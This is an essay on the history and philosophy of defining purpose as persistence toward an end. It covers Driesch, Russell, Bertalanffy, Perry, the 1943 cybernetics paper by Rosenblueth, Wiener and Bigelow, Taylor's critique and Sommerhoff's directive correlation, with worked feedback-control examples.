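# Purpose defined as persistence toward an end: the cybernetic accounts and their critics

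## What a definition of purpose by persistence tries to do

A goal-directed system is one whose activity is directed to an end, a state it reaches, approaches or keeps. People are the familiar example because they can say what they are after, but biologists also describe embryos and hunting animals this way, and engineers describe some machines this way. In the 1940s and 1950s, several writers connected with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, tried to say what these cases have in common without mentioning minds or even life. They proposed, roughly, that a system is directed to an end if it keeps reaching or approaching that end when something disturbs it. A rival tradition holds that purpose begins with the needs of a living thing, and that a machine has only the purposes its makers and users give it.

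One way to put the disagreement is to ask whether a homing missile and a falcon have a purpose in the same sense. When an aircraft turns, the missile chasing it turns too, and a falcon does the same when a pigeon swerves. Engineers have long guided missiles by proportional navigation, in which the pursuer's turn rate = N × (rate of change of λ), where λ is the direction of its line of sight to the target and N is a constant called the gain. If that direction stays steady while the distance shrinks, the two are on course to collide and the pursuer can fly straight on. According to *Visual versus visual-inertial guidance in hawks pursuing terrestrial targets* (2023), the same rule closely models the steering of falcons, bats and some predatory flies. One difference is that the falcon starves if it keeps missing, whereas the missile gains nothing by a hit.

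### Why teleology fell into discredit, and why biologists kept it

Explanation by ends is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. By the 1940s the word had a poor reputation in science. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the founding paper of the cybernetic view, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) blamed this mainly on the idea that a teleological cause comes later than its effect. If the falcon swerves because of a capture that is still two seconds away, the future seems to act on the present. They thought that when scientists rejected this idea, they also stopped recognizing that purpose matters.

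The worry that purpose involves backward causation has a fairly short reply. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), points out that a knife has the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. An outcome that never happens cannot cause anything, so the function has to depend on some present capacity of the knife. The same goes for a missile that runs out of fuel before it reaches the aircraft. This reply seems sufficient, but it doesn't explain which present fact about the missile makes the aircraft its goal. A definition by persistence is one attempt to identify that fact.

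Vitalism, the doctrine that life involves something beyond physics and chemistry, further damaged teleology's reputation. Its best-known modern defender, the German embryologist Hans Driesch, started from experiments. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux punctured one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo, as if each cell carried instructions for its own part. *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (Bolduc 2023) recounts how Driesch investigated the same question in sea urchins. He shook the first two cells apart, expecting half-larvae, but the next morning he found whole swimming larvae of half the usual size. Later he cut older embryos in two across the middle, and each half replaced what it had lost and formed a correctly proportioned gut.

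In *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), Driesch argued from such results that no machine could be building the embryo. If almost any fragment of the embryo can build the whole, he reasoned, then every fragment must contain the complete machine, even when the fragments overlap, and no machine stays the same when an experimenter removes or rearranges its parts at will. He concluded that a non-physical agent guides development, and named it entelechy, after Aristotle. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that entelechy yielded no new laws, and the biochemist Joseph Needham that nobody could locate or measure it. Driesch's premise about machines is the weak step, because he had ruled out only a fixed arrangement of parts in space. Biologists went on to propose other kinds of mechanism. Charles Child suggested gradients of metabolic activity that readjust to the size of whatever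 piece remains.

The observations remained valid, though, and Driesch kept them separate from his explanation of them. He remarked that a fellow vitalist's argument from the adaptive behaviour of organisms proved only teleology, "which is a broader concept than vitalism". The cybernetic writers accepted teleology in this broader sense, that some systems are directed to ends, and looked for a physical account of it.

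Biologists, meanwhile, could not do their work without asking what things are for. In the 1960s they asked what the thymus is for and found that it supplies cells that help control immunity, a finding that contributed to research on cancer, autoimmune disease and transplant rejection. The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy tried to define when such talk is legitimate. *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution* (Drack, 2015) reports that he rejected both conscious foresight and reversed causation as readings of teleology in biology. He accepted teleology in description, because finding out what a thorn or a sense organ is good for adds to knowledge, but not in explanation, which had to be causal. Even so, words like "regulation" and "regeneration" already refer to a state that the organism preserves or restores. The definitions of the 1940s were meant to clarify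 what it means to refer to such a state.

### Russell's marks

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell drew up the most useful list of what needs defining in his 1945 book *The Directiveness of Organic Activities*. An abridged chapter from it appeared later as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). His marks of goal-directed activity, which he thought normally though not invariably valid, are these:

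1. Action stops once the organism has reached the goal.
2. If it has not reached the goal, action usually goes on.
3. The action may vary. Where one method fails the organism may try another, and where several methods normally work together, more of one can make up for less of another.
4. Different routes and different beginnings can lead to the same goal, so that the end state is more constant than the way of reaching it.
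5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

The evidence for the first mark includes an experiment on rabbits. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until the number returns to normal, and a rabbit that has received extra blood destroys the surplus. If an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly puts the same amount back, neither process starts. The activity therefore depends on the state of the blood, whether or not the rabbit's own efforts produced it. Similarly, a beetle on its back stops struggling when someone gives it an object to cling to.

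Russell's example of variation was *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached in a tube. When irritating particles stream onto it, it bends away. If that fails, it reverses the beat of the fine hairs that draw water towards it. It then contracts into the tube repeatedly, for ten minutes or more, and finally breaks loose and swims off. Wounds show the compensating kind of variation. They close as the tissue beneath contracts and skin cells spread across. When the surgeon Alexis Carrel blocked either process, the other sped up, so the wound healed along the same curve over time.

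Some examples are weaker. A northern flicker, a woodpecker that normally lays five to nine eggs, once laid seventy-one in seventy-three days while someone kept taking all but one from the nest. Russell counted this as persistence towards a full clutch. It could just as easily be a reflex triggered by a nearly empty nest, and the egg count is consistent with both descriptions.

Russell held that no inorganic system shares this directiveness and that mechanism cannot explain it. His list does little to support him. A heating system with a thermostat stops when the room is warm, keeps running while it is cold, and reaches the same temperature from many starting points, so it has the first, second and fourth marks. It lacks the third only because it usually has one way to heat the room, and an engineer could add another. The fifth is too loose to settle much, since the weather also limits what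 a furnace does without determining it.

### Equifinality

Russell's fourth mark has an older name, equifinality. Driesch's example of it was *Tubularia*, a small marine polyp that regrows its head from a cut stem. The new head begins as two rings of rudimentary tentacles. Driesch let the rings form and then cut off the outer one. Some stems finished the remaining ring, pushed out the incomplete head and budded the rest afterwards. Some dissolved the remaining ring and began again. Others made two rings out of the one. He compared the stems to someone who finds the paper too small while sketching a landscape and can join on a second sheet, rub everything out, or squeeze the drawing to fit. He assumed that hidden differences, perhaps in age or metabolism, decided which course a stem took.

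Driesch expressly declined to argue from equifinality to vitalism "in this easy way", although popular accounts, such as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, which cites Bertalanffy, say that it led him there. The mismatch may arise partly because Driesch used the word for different routes from the same starting point, while Bertalanffy also applied it to different starting points, such as a whole egg and a half egg that both become a complete larva.

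Bertalanffy thought physics could account for equifinality once it looked beyond closed systems. In a sealed vessel, what the chemist puts in at the start largely fixes the final mixture. An organism is an open system, and as Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, stressed, it lives by a continuous inflow and outflow of material. A simple case shows why that matters. Let a substance enter a cell at a constant rate *a* and break down at a rate proportional to the amount present, *x*, with *k* as the constant of proportion:

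d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *kx*, so that *x*(*t*) = *a*/*k* + (*x*₀ − *a*/*k*)e^(−*kt*).

The starting amount *x*₀ appears only in a term that dies away, so the amount approaches *a*/*k* from any start. Explaining this doesn't require entelechy, or apparently purpose, because water in a basin with the tap running and the drain open settles at one level in much the same way. Equifinality is therefore easier to produce than Driesch or Bertalanffy supposed, and a definition of purpose that relied on it alone would count many systems like the basin as purposeful.

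### Perry's thermostat

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had seen this difficulty in 1917. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he distinguished a tendency to equilibrium from a tendency to maintain equilibrium. A clock running down tends to equilibrium, while a clock that rewound itself whenever its spring went slack would tend to maintain it, and would in that respect resemble an organism. He wrote the second pattern as O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁, where O₁ is the system's initial state, Eₐ is the change the environment makes to it, and Oᵣ is the system's response, which cancels that change. The formula assumes that the environment varies independently of the system, that the system has its own reserve of energy, and that its response always has the size and direction needed to restore the initial state.

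A candle flame fails this test because it does nothing to counteract a gust of wind. It recovers its shape only because the gust passes and the original causes operate as before. The basin also fails. Its level returns to where it was after someone tips in a bucket of water, but if someone widens the drain, the level drops and stays down because nothing opens the tap. A house with a thermostat passes because the furnace runs longer when someone leaves a window open. Perry admitted that this contrast depends on where one draws the boundary. Counter-action appears only if one treats the house as the system and the cold air as an intrusion. A physicist who treated both as one system would find a single process obeying physical laws.

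He also allowed for ends that the system has not yet reached. In growth, each response combines with the circumstances to produce the next stage in an orderly series, until the organism matures and only maintains itself. A migrating bird leaves before the cold arrives, so its journey as a whole offsets the winter, even though no single wingbeat offsets anything.

Perry still declined to call this purpose. Given the rule by which a thermostat works and a drop in temperature, one can deduce what the furnace will do. The response occurs because of the stimulus, and the constant result merely describes the rule. He argued that one could say the response occurs because of the result only if the response depended on the result itself. He reserved "purpose" for behaviour that a system can modify, but granted that it would not be nonsense to use the word more widely. He thus gave a definition very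 close to the cybernetic one twenty-six years earlier, along with a reason for doubting it.

### The terms, and where goals come from

Suppose a woman sets out on foot to post a letter. A *disturbance* is a change, inside or outside a system, that would keep the system from its end if it did not compensate. A blister is a disturbance, and so is a closed street on her route, but a closed street across town is not. *Persistence* is compensating for disturbances, within some range, so that the system still reaches or approaches the end. The woman persists if she takes a side street, or binds up her heel and walks on. *Plasticity* is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes, as she would if she left from work instead of home, or caught a bus. Perry used "plastic" for behaviour that can be modified, which is a different idea. *Tenacity* is the degree of persistence,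 measured by how large, varied and lasting the disturbances are that she overcomes. It can vary with the kind of disturbance, so she may find a way around many closed streets but turn back when it starts to rain.

None of these definitions refers to what the woman knows or wants, although she does know and want things. Persistence can also occur with very little plasticity. Russell described a pair of sparrows that built a nest in his roof gutter, lost it when the gutter was cleared, and rebuilt it there several times.

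The definitions also leave out how a system came to be. Engineers designed the missile, and evolution shaped the falcon. *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law* (2021) found that even inexperienced gyrfalcons fit the rule that describes peregrines, though with a lower gain, which suggests that they inherit at least the rule's form. A mechanism might also arise by accident. For example, a strip of metal in a rock might bend as it warms, narrowing a crack through which hot spring water flows, and straighten as it cools. It would keep the rock near one temperature, though nobody designed it and it did not evolve by natural selection. Perry thought the human origin of thermostats "accidental" to what they are, and saw no reason why such mechanisms could not have arisen in nature. If being goal-directed is only a matter of persistence, he was right, and the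 rock has a goal as much as the falcon does. Someone who finds that absurd presumably thinks the definition must include a history of design or selection, or a need of the system's own.

The question is how persistence and purpose depend on each other. Purpose may consist in persistence, or persistence may only be a sign that lets an observer recognise a purpose that consists in something else. Or purpose may lie in a need or an intention, and persistence may be one of its effects.

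## Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow: purpose as control by error

### From gunnery to a definition

The cybernetic definition of purpose grew out of a problem in gunnery. In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, to offer his services. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) describes the device Wiener then worked on, an anti-aircraft predictor meant to calculate where an enemy aircraft would be moments later. Gunners needed one because a shell took up to twenty seconds to reach the right height, and by then the aircraft might be two miles further on (Malapi-Nelson, 2015, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*).

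Wiener's partner was Julian Bigelow, an engineer who also flew aeroplanes. Bigelow pointed out that air resistance and the strength of the airframe rule out many sudden turns for a pilot under fire. The pilot's remaining movements might be regular enough to predict statistically. To collect data, Bigelow built a simulator in which a volunteer used a sluggish joystick to keep a red spot of light on a white one as it ran round the walls of a room, jumping at the corners. The volunteers were very consistent. The predictor extrapolated from an aircraft's recent path, compared its forecasts with where the aircraft went, and used the difference to improve later forecasts.

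The project failed as a weapon, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one. Engineers had used this principle, negative feedback, in steam-engine governors and thermostats since the nineteenth century. The new step was to apply it to everything that seems to pursue a goal, including people. Pickering traces that step to the thinking of Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist and friend of Wiener's. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published the result in 1943.

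### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues began by limiting the study of an object to its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning the outside events that modify it. They called this approach "behavioristic" and contrasted it with "functional" study, which examines how the object works inside. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings that an observer can detect from outside. Because that definition covers almost everything, they narrowed it by a series of divisions.

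Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, even if the object took in that energy earlier. A thrown stone is passive, since all its energy comes from the throw. They also count a bird's soaring as passive, because the bird controls energy that stays in the air around it. They look for purpose only within active behaviour, which keeps stones from having purposes but excludes too much. A vulture circling on a rising current in search of a carcass is passive, so its search would not count as purposeful.

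Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called active behaviour *purposeful* if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague and even "operationally largely meaningless", but they thought voluntary action showed that the concept was sound. When someone decides to drink from a glass, the muscles follow without separate commands. They argued that an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex sets off movements but not a purpose. They therefore called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact.

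Most machines have no purpose by this standard. Engineers design a roulette wheel to be random. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun can hit a target, but its owner can equally well fire it at random. But Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". They took the same view of servomechanisms in general, as engineers call machines that correct their own output.

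Under the 1943 definition, purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal modify it while it is going on. The torpedo's behaviour is teleological, but a snake's strike at a frog is not, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye through the brain to the muscles. Engineers also speak of feedback when an amplifier returns some of its output to its input with the same sign. The definition excludes this positive feedback because it strengthens a signal without correcting anything.

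Finally, teleological behaviour may be *predictive*. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat forecasts one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of a higher order still. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because prediction needs information about both time and at least one dimension of space, and smell tells the dog only about distance. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow guessed that a rat or a dog could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of the difference between humans and other mammals.

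The falcons in the previous section make this last division less secure, because their steering rule brings them to the meeting point without calculating where it is. The cat's path could be predictive in the same way even if nothing in the cat extrapolates. "Predictive" might describe either the path or the mechanism that produces it, and we cannot tell from the path which mechanism is at work.

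They conceded that their divisions were arbitrary and that one could sort behaviour in other ways, for example by whether output is proportional to input. They wanted a single analysis for machines and organisms, although the two differ greatly in their internal workings. A television receiver of the time built its picture by scanning one point after another, about twenty million a second, while the human eye uses some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once. But they thought nobody had yet found a qualitative difference that would call for separate methods. Those who hold that purpose begins with a living thing's needs believe that such a difference exists.

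### A worked controller

The simplest controller of this kind measures its error at each step and removes a fixed fraction of it. Let *e* be the error, *k* the fraction removed, which engineers call the gain, and *d* a constant push from outside, such as a current that carries a torpedo sideways. Then

*e*(next) = (1 − *k*)*e* + *d*.

Suppose the error is 8, there is no push, and *k* = 0.5. The error falls to 4, then 2, then 1. If a wave raises it from 1 to 6, the next value is 3 and the error shrinks again. The controller therefore persists, although it has no information about waves and responds only to the error they cause.

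With *k* = 2.5, the controller subtracts two and a half times the error at each step. Starting again from 8, the error goes to −12, then 18, then −27. Every correction is in the right direction but much too large. Without a push, the error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. When *k* is above 1, the controller overshoots each time, and when *k* is exactly 2, the error swings between 8 and −8 forever.

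Rosenblueth and colleagues attributed the growing swings to inadequately damped feedback. They imagined a machine steering towards a moving light. When it overshoots, the light acts on it more strongly from the other side, and it turns back too far. They added that such feedback becomes positive only at certain frequencies of oscillation. The change to positive feedback depends on delay, which the simple rule lacks. If the controller acts on the error it measured one step earlier, the rule becomes *e*(next) = *e* − *k* × *e*(previous). With *k* = 1.5, the undelayed controller still closes in, through 8, −4, 2 and −1. The delayed one, after two readings of 8, gives −4, −16, −10, 14 and 29, and its swings continue to grow. The error has sometimes changed sign by the time a correction takes effect, and the correction then adds to it.

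They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance between the two kinds of swinging is only slight evidence for that, but the comparison showed that the idea of feedback could help explain failures as well as successes.

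The patient is also a problem for the definition. If his feedback has become positive, his reaching is no longer teleological in their sense, and he isn't compensating for disturbances. Yet they wrote that his purpose "will not be fulfilled", which implies that he still has one. It is natural to say this, presumably because he has decided to drink. A machine with the same fault has made no such decision, so it is less clear what would give it a purpose that it fails to fulfil.

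A constant push has a milder effect. With *k* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, an error of 8 falls to 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and settles at 2, where the controller removes 1 at every step and the push adds 1 back. The resting error is always *d*/*k*, so a higher gain reduces it but does not eliminate it. Engineers can eliminate it by adding a correction based on the sum of past errors, which keeps changing until the error is zero.

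An observer could easily misidentify the goal of the controller that settles at 2. Its rule, *e*(next) = 0.5*e* + 1, can be rewritten as *e*(next) − 2 = 0.5(*e* − 2), which describes an undisturbed controller whose goal is 2. The observer could not distinguish the two from a record of their movements, however long. They would have to look inside the controller or remove the current to find out whether the extra 1 comes from the controller or the current.

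### Two tensions in the text

The 1943 paper is inconsistent about whether purpose requires feedback. Its classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike. But Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time.

The words "at some time" might reconcile the two statements in the case of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. But that earlier glimpse is not feedback as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined it, because the error in a strike does not alter that strike. One could instead treat a series of strikes as a single behaviour. A snake that misses may look and strike again, and each miss can then correct the next attempt.

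This doesn't help with their other example, a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light. The person who aimed the machine received a signal from the goal, but the machine never does, so any feedback belongs to the two together. The same is true of a gun, yet they had just denied that a gun's behaviour is purposeful. It is also true of an anti-aircraft shell, which nothing corrects after it leaves the barrel, although the crew can correct the next shot. It would have been more consistent to drop the category of purposeful behaviour without feedback, or to assign the purpose to the larger system. Instead, they gave "teleological" a precise meaning by reserving it for control by negative feedback, but left "purposeful" as vague as before.

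Their method also conflicts with their definition. They proposed to ignore internal structure, yet they defined teleology as control by the difference between an object's present state and its final one, which seems to describe how the object works inside. Suppose two torpedoes follow the same curved path to the same ship. One steers by the sound of the ship's engines. The other cannot detect sound and follows a recorded series of turns that happens to match the ship's course. Their output is identical, but only the first is controlled by its error.

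The best defence is that an experimenter can distinguish the two torpedoes without opening either. If the ship turns unexpectedly, the listening torpedo turns and the other continues on its recorded course. Feedback then concerns how output depends on input, which is what behaviouristic study was supposed to examine. I think this defence largely works, but it changes the method. The observer now has to ask what the torpedo would have done if the ship had moved differently, as well as what it did. The 1943 paper has no account of such counterfactuals, or of how wide a range of them matters.

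### What "intrinsically purposeful" meant

The Hungarian philosopher Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, explained the sense in which the torpedo's purpose is internal by comparing the torpedo with a hunting rifle. The rifle works the same way whether its bullet hits an animal or flies off into the air, so one can explain how it works without studying the animal. But the whole operation of a target-seeking torpedo changes when a target appears, and nobody can describe what the torpedo is doing without mentioning the target.

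In the 1943 paper, "intrinsic" meant only that seeking the target belongs to the torpedo's operation, wherever the goal came from. A torpedo can be intrinsically purposeful in this sense even though engineers gave it its goal. The phrase "intrinsic purpose" more often refers to a purpose that a system has on its own account, rather than one derived from a maker or user. The 1943 argument does not show that a torpedo has a purpose of that kind, and the philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that such a machine serves a purpose without having one.

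It is also unclear what the torpedo's goal is. Rózsahegyi reports that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem in 1963. The definition makes the goal a final condition, here the collision, but it also requires signals from the goal to guide the torpedo. Since a collision that has not happened yet cannot send signals and the ship can, Scheffler concluded that the goal on this view must be the ship, which exists throughout the chase.

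Rózsahegyi doubted that this was quite right, because one object can serve opposite goals. A light-sensitive machine may seek a lamp or avoid it. The lamp sends the same signals in both cases, and the machine's wiring determines how it responds to them. She concluded that the goal is a relation between the machine and the object, and that the machine's internal structure contains this relation as a possibility before it comes about. This seems to be the best reading of the 1943 definition. It requires no influence from the future, since the structure already exists, but it means that purpose cannot be defined without reference to structure.

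She went on to argue that human aims must enter the explanation after all. An engineer designed the wiring with the final relation in mind, so one cannot explain why the machine has this goal rather than another without mentioning the engineer. That is correct about how the machine got its goal, but the definition is about what it is to have one.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

By 1950 Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made the subject well known, and in it he had described the 1943 paper as the statement of a programme for experiments. Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, thought the programme rested on poor definitions and went through them in detail in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow, and Taylor wrote a rejoinder. All three pieces appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of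 Science*, the journal that had published the original paper.

Some of Taylor's objections concerned wording. He noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also complained that the three had never defined "correlation", which ordinarily can mean almost any relation between two things. According to Malapi-Nelson, Rosenblueth and Wiener suggested that some of his difficulties were merely verbal and declined to discuss others. That reply was fair enough for the still object, since the three had admitted in 1943 that their definition of behaviour was too broad to be useful until other terms narrowed it, and a still object supplies no energy and so is not active.

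The complaint about "correlation" was more serious because it led to the charge that the definition covers everything. Whatever a thing does, it ends up in some relation to something else, so any outcome could count as a goal. For example, a clock that stops at eleven has reached a definite final position at a definite time. The answer, as Rózsahegyi presents it, is that stopping at eleven does not help explain how the clock ran beforehand. A final condition counts as a goal only if it belongs to the organisation of the behaviour, and negative feedback connects the condition to the behaviour. This is a good answer, but it relies on the feedback mechanism and abandons the looser definition that Taylor was attacking.

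Taylor then proposed a counterexample, a torpedo that a ship pulls by a cable attached to its nose. As Malapi-Nelson reports the argument, this torpedo would also qualify as a teleological machine, because it would eventually reach the ship and the cable would correct any deviation on the way. According to Malapi-Nelson, the strongest point in the reply was that Taylor was still thinking in terms of Newtonian physics, whereas causes in complex systems act in non-linear ways. That seems weak, since a simple thermostat is hardly a complex system. A better reply, from the 1943 classification, is that the towed torpedo is passive, because the ship supplies the energy.

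We can repair the example by putting a motor and a winch on board so that the torpedo reels itself in. Now it is active, it reaches the ship, and the taut cable pulls it back into line when a wave pushes it aside. But the error still doesn't control the motor. The winch turns in the same way whether or not the torpedo is on course, and it goes on winding if the cable snaps. Whether the torpedo therefore lacks a goal depends on whether goal-directedness requires a particular kind of mechanism or only the compensation that the mechanism usually produces. The 1943 paper treats these as the same thing, but they are different, because this torpedo compensates for being pushed off course without using error to control its motor.

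Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He might have added that we say a torpedo is after a ship because we know that navies use torpedoes to sink ships. Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that the designer's purposes are irrelevant. Rózsahegyi reports that, in their view, the goal of a torpedo that steers by sound is the source of the sound, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit.

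Their most vivid argument for this was a case in which a machine's behaviour departs from its designer's purpose. An engineer builds a radar-controlled gun to seek enemy aircraft. The commanding officer of the post drives past, and the gun follows his car and destroys it. They thought the gun's purpose was then plainly different from the designer's. The example shows that we cannot infer a machine's goal from its designer's intention. It is less clear that the gun acquired a purpose of its own, because the story involves two kinds of error. The gun can correct its aim when it points to the left of the car, and that error is internal to its operation. But it cannot detect that it has chosen the wrong target, because the target is wrong only in relation to what the engineer and the army wanted.

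They also asked the reader to consider a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, steered either by a driver or by mechanical sense organs and controls. They expected the reader to agree that this would make no important difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour. They held that if the concept of purpose applies to living things, it also applies to machines that show the same observable traits.

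Rosenblueth and Wiener may be right about the chase itself, but over a longer period the two cars would probably behave differently. If the driver recognised the man as his brother, or heard that the police were waiting round the corner, he might brake, whereas the driverless car would carry on. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this, since braking is behaviour too, and say that the driver simply has a richer set of goals. Their opponent could reply that the word "purpose" refers to this richness. In either case, an observer who watched only the pursuit would have too little evidence to say that the driver and the mechanism have a purpose in the same sense.

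They dismissed the suggestion that they were treating machines like men. The historian Peter Galison, in passages that a reader annotated on Hypothesis (2022), quotes them as saying that for scientific purposes it was "irrelevant" whether machines "are or can be like men". They meant that people and machines do not differ as objects of scientific inquiry. This is a claim about method, and a critic could accept it and still deny that a torpedo has a purpose, just as someone can use the same thermometer on a person and a stone without concluding that both can have a fever.

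They also rebuked Taylor for criticising their idea of purpose without offering one of his own. In his rejoinder he accepted the rebuke but denied that the omission had weakened his criticisms. He then proposed that behaviour is purposeful if the agent desires some future state of affairs and behaves in a way that it believes will bring that state about. Neither the belief nor the desire has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

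This account has two clear advantages. It explains how someone can look for matches when there are none to send him signals. It also fits the fact, which Taylor mentioned, that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. If purpose were just a pattern of behaviour, it would be odd that a person can usually know his own purpose without the observations that everyone else needs. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have pointed to their own remark that in a voluntary act we select a purpose and not a movement, but that remark is about what happens inside the agent, so it moves them some way towards Taylor's position.

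Taylor's account doesn't say what a tacit belief or an unfelt desire is. If we infer the man's belief about the chair from the way he sat down, we might also infer a torpedo's "belief" about a ship from the way it steers, and then the torpedo would have a purpose by Taylor's definition too. To exclude the torpedo, he would need a reason to think that such behaviour reveals a belief in the man but not in the torpedo. In the rejoinder, Taylor also noted that Perry, who refused to credit the thermostat with a purpose, had examined a virtually identical thesis in 1917.

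## Sommerhoff: purpose as directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff, a theoretical biologist working in England, centred his definition of purpose on counterfactuals, such as what a torpedo would have done if its target had moved differently. The 1943 paper had no account of these. In *Analytical biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) looked for a single pattern behind adaptation, a word he used broadly enough to cover "the various forms of purposiveness found in nature". According to *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function* (Wallenmaier, 1973), every later philosophical definition of this kind, including that of the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, started from Sommerhoff's.

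### The definition

Sommerhoff began with the idea that a response is appropriate only in relation to other things. If an anti-aircraft gun swings to the left, nobody can say whether that was the right move without knowing where the aircraft is, where the gun stands and what is supposed to happen next. He named and dated four parts:

- The *coenetic variable*, at time t₀, is an earlier event or state that influences both the response and the circumstance it has to fit. The name comes from the Greek *koinos*, common.
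- The *response*, at t₁, is what the system does.
- The *environmental circumstance*, also at t₁, is the part of the situation that the response has to fit.
- The *focal condition*, at a later time t₂, serves as the goal.

Hot weather tends to warm a person's body, but it also makes the person sweat more, so the body stays at its normal temperature. The hot weather is the coenetic variable, the warming effect is the circumstance, the sweating is the response, and the normal temperature is the focal condition. "Environmental" has a wide sense here, since the warming happens inside the body.

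Sommerhoff called a response *directively correlated* with a circumstance if two conditions hold over a set of values the coenetic variable could have had. First, any change in the coenetic variable within that set changes both the response and the circumstance. Second, the possible responses and circumstances match up in pairs, so that every matching pair leads to the focal condition and no mismatched pair does.

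The first condition excludes a thermos flask, which keeps its contents hot in a cold room but doesn't do anything different when the room gets colder. Wallenmaier called this "pseudo-self-regulation" and gave a turtle's shell as another example. The second condition excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a passing cloud dims a farmyard and makes a hen turn her head. Night later falls, but it would have fallen whether or not she had turned her head.

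The definition uses the focal condition only as the outcome that determines which pairs match, so the condition does not have to affect the earlier response.

### A gun that leads its target

Sommerhoff's example was an anti-aircraft gun, but a slower target makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a gun on the shore fires at a boat crossing in front of it at a steady speed *v*, and the shell takes 2 seconds to arrive. The boat moves 2*v* metres in that time, so the gunner must aim 2*v* metres ahead of it. The mounting lets him shift his aim by at most 15 metres, so he can hit boats moving at up to 15/2 = 7.5 metres per second.

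The coenetic variable is the boat's speed when the gunner sights it. That speed determines both the response, which is how far ahead he aims, and the circumstance, which is how the boat is moving when he fires. The focal condition is the hit two seconds later. A second gun beside the first has its mounting rusted in place, so it always fires 8 metres ahead.

| Speed of boat (m/s) | Lead needed (m) | Adjustable gun misses by (m) | Rusted gun misses by (m) |
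|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 15 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 18 | 3 | 10 |

If the boat travels at 4 metres per second, both guns fire 8 metres ahead and both hit. A complete film of the two shots would show no difference between them. Yet the first shot was directed at the boat and the second was a fluke, because at 5 metres per second the first gun would have hit and the second would have missed. The definition needs counterfactuals because directive correlation relates two sets of possible values, and any one occasion supplies only one value from each.

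Sommerhoff wrote that the physical system must be "objectively so conditioned" that the pairs match. Firing at more boats would give an observer evidence of how the gun is conditioned, but the claim is about the gun as it was when it fired, even if nobody fires it again. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, notes that counterfactuals are also attractive because they allow a system to have a goal it doesn't reach, although they bring their own difficulties.

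The table treats the boat as a point. If the boat is 4 metres long and the gunner aims at its middle, a shell that lands up to 2 metres off still hits, so the rusted gun succeeds at every speed from 3 to 5. It still shows no directive correlation, because its aim does not vary with the boat's speed. The boat's length also creates a problem for the second condition. Several different leads will hit the same boat, so some mismatched pairs succeed, and on a strict reading even the adjustable gun fails the condition. A reasonable repair is to require only that no single response would succeed across the whole range, just as no single lead will hit a 4-metre boat at every speed from 0 to 7.5.

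### Prediction without feedback

Sommerhoff's definition does not specify how the response comes to match the circumstance. Feedback can produce the match, but so can prediction. The gunner might use a printed table, a calculating machine or long experience, and in each case nothing corrects the shell after it leaves the barrel.

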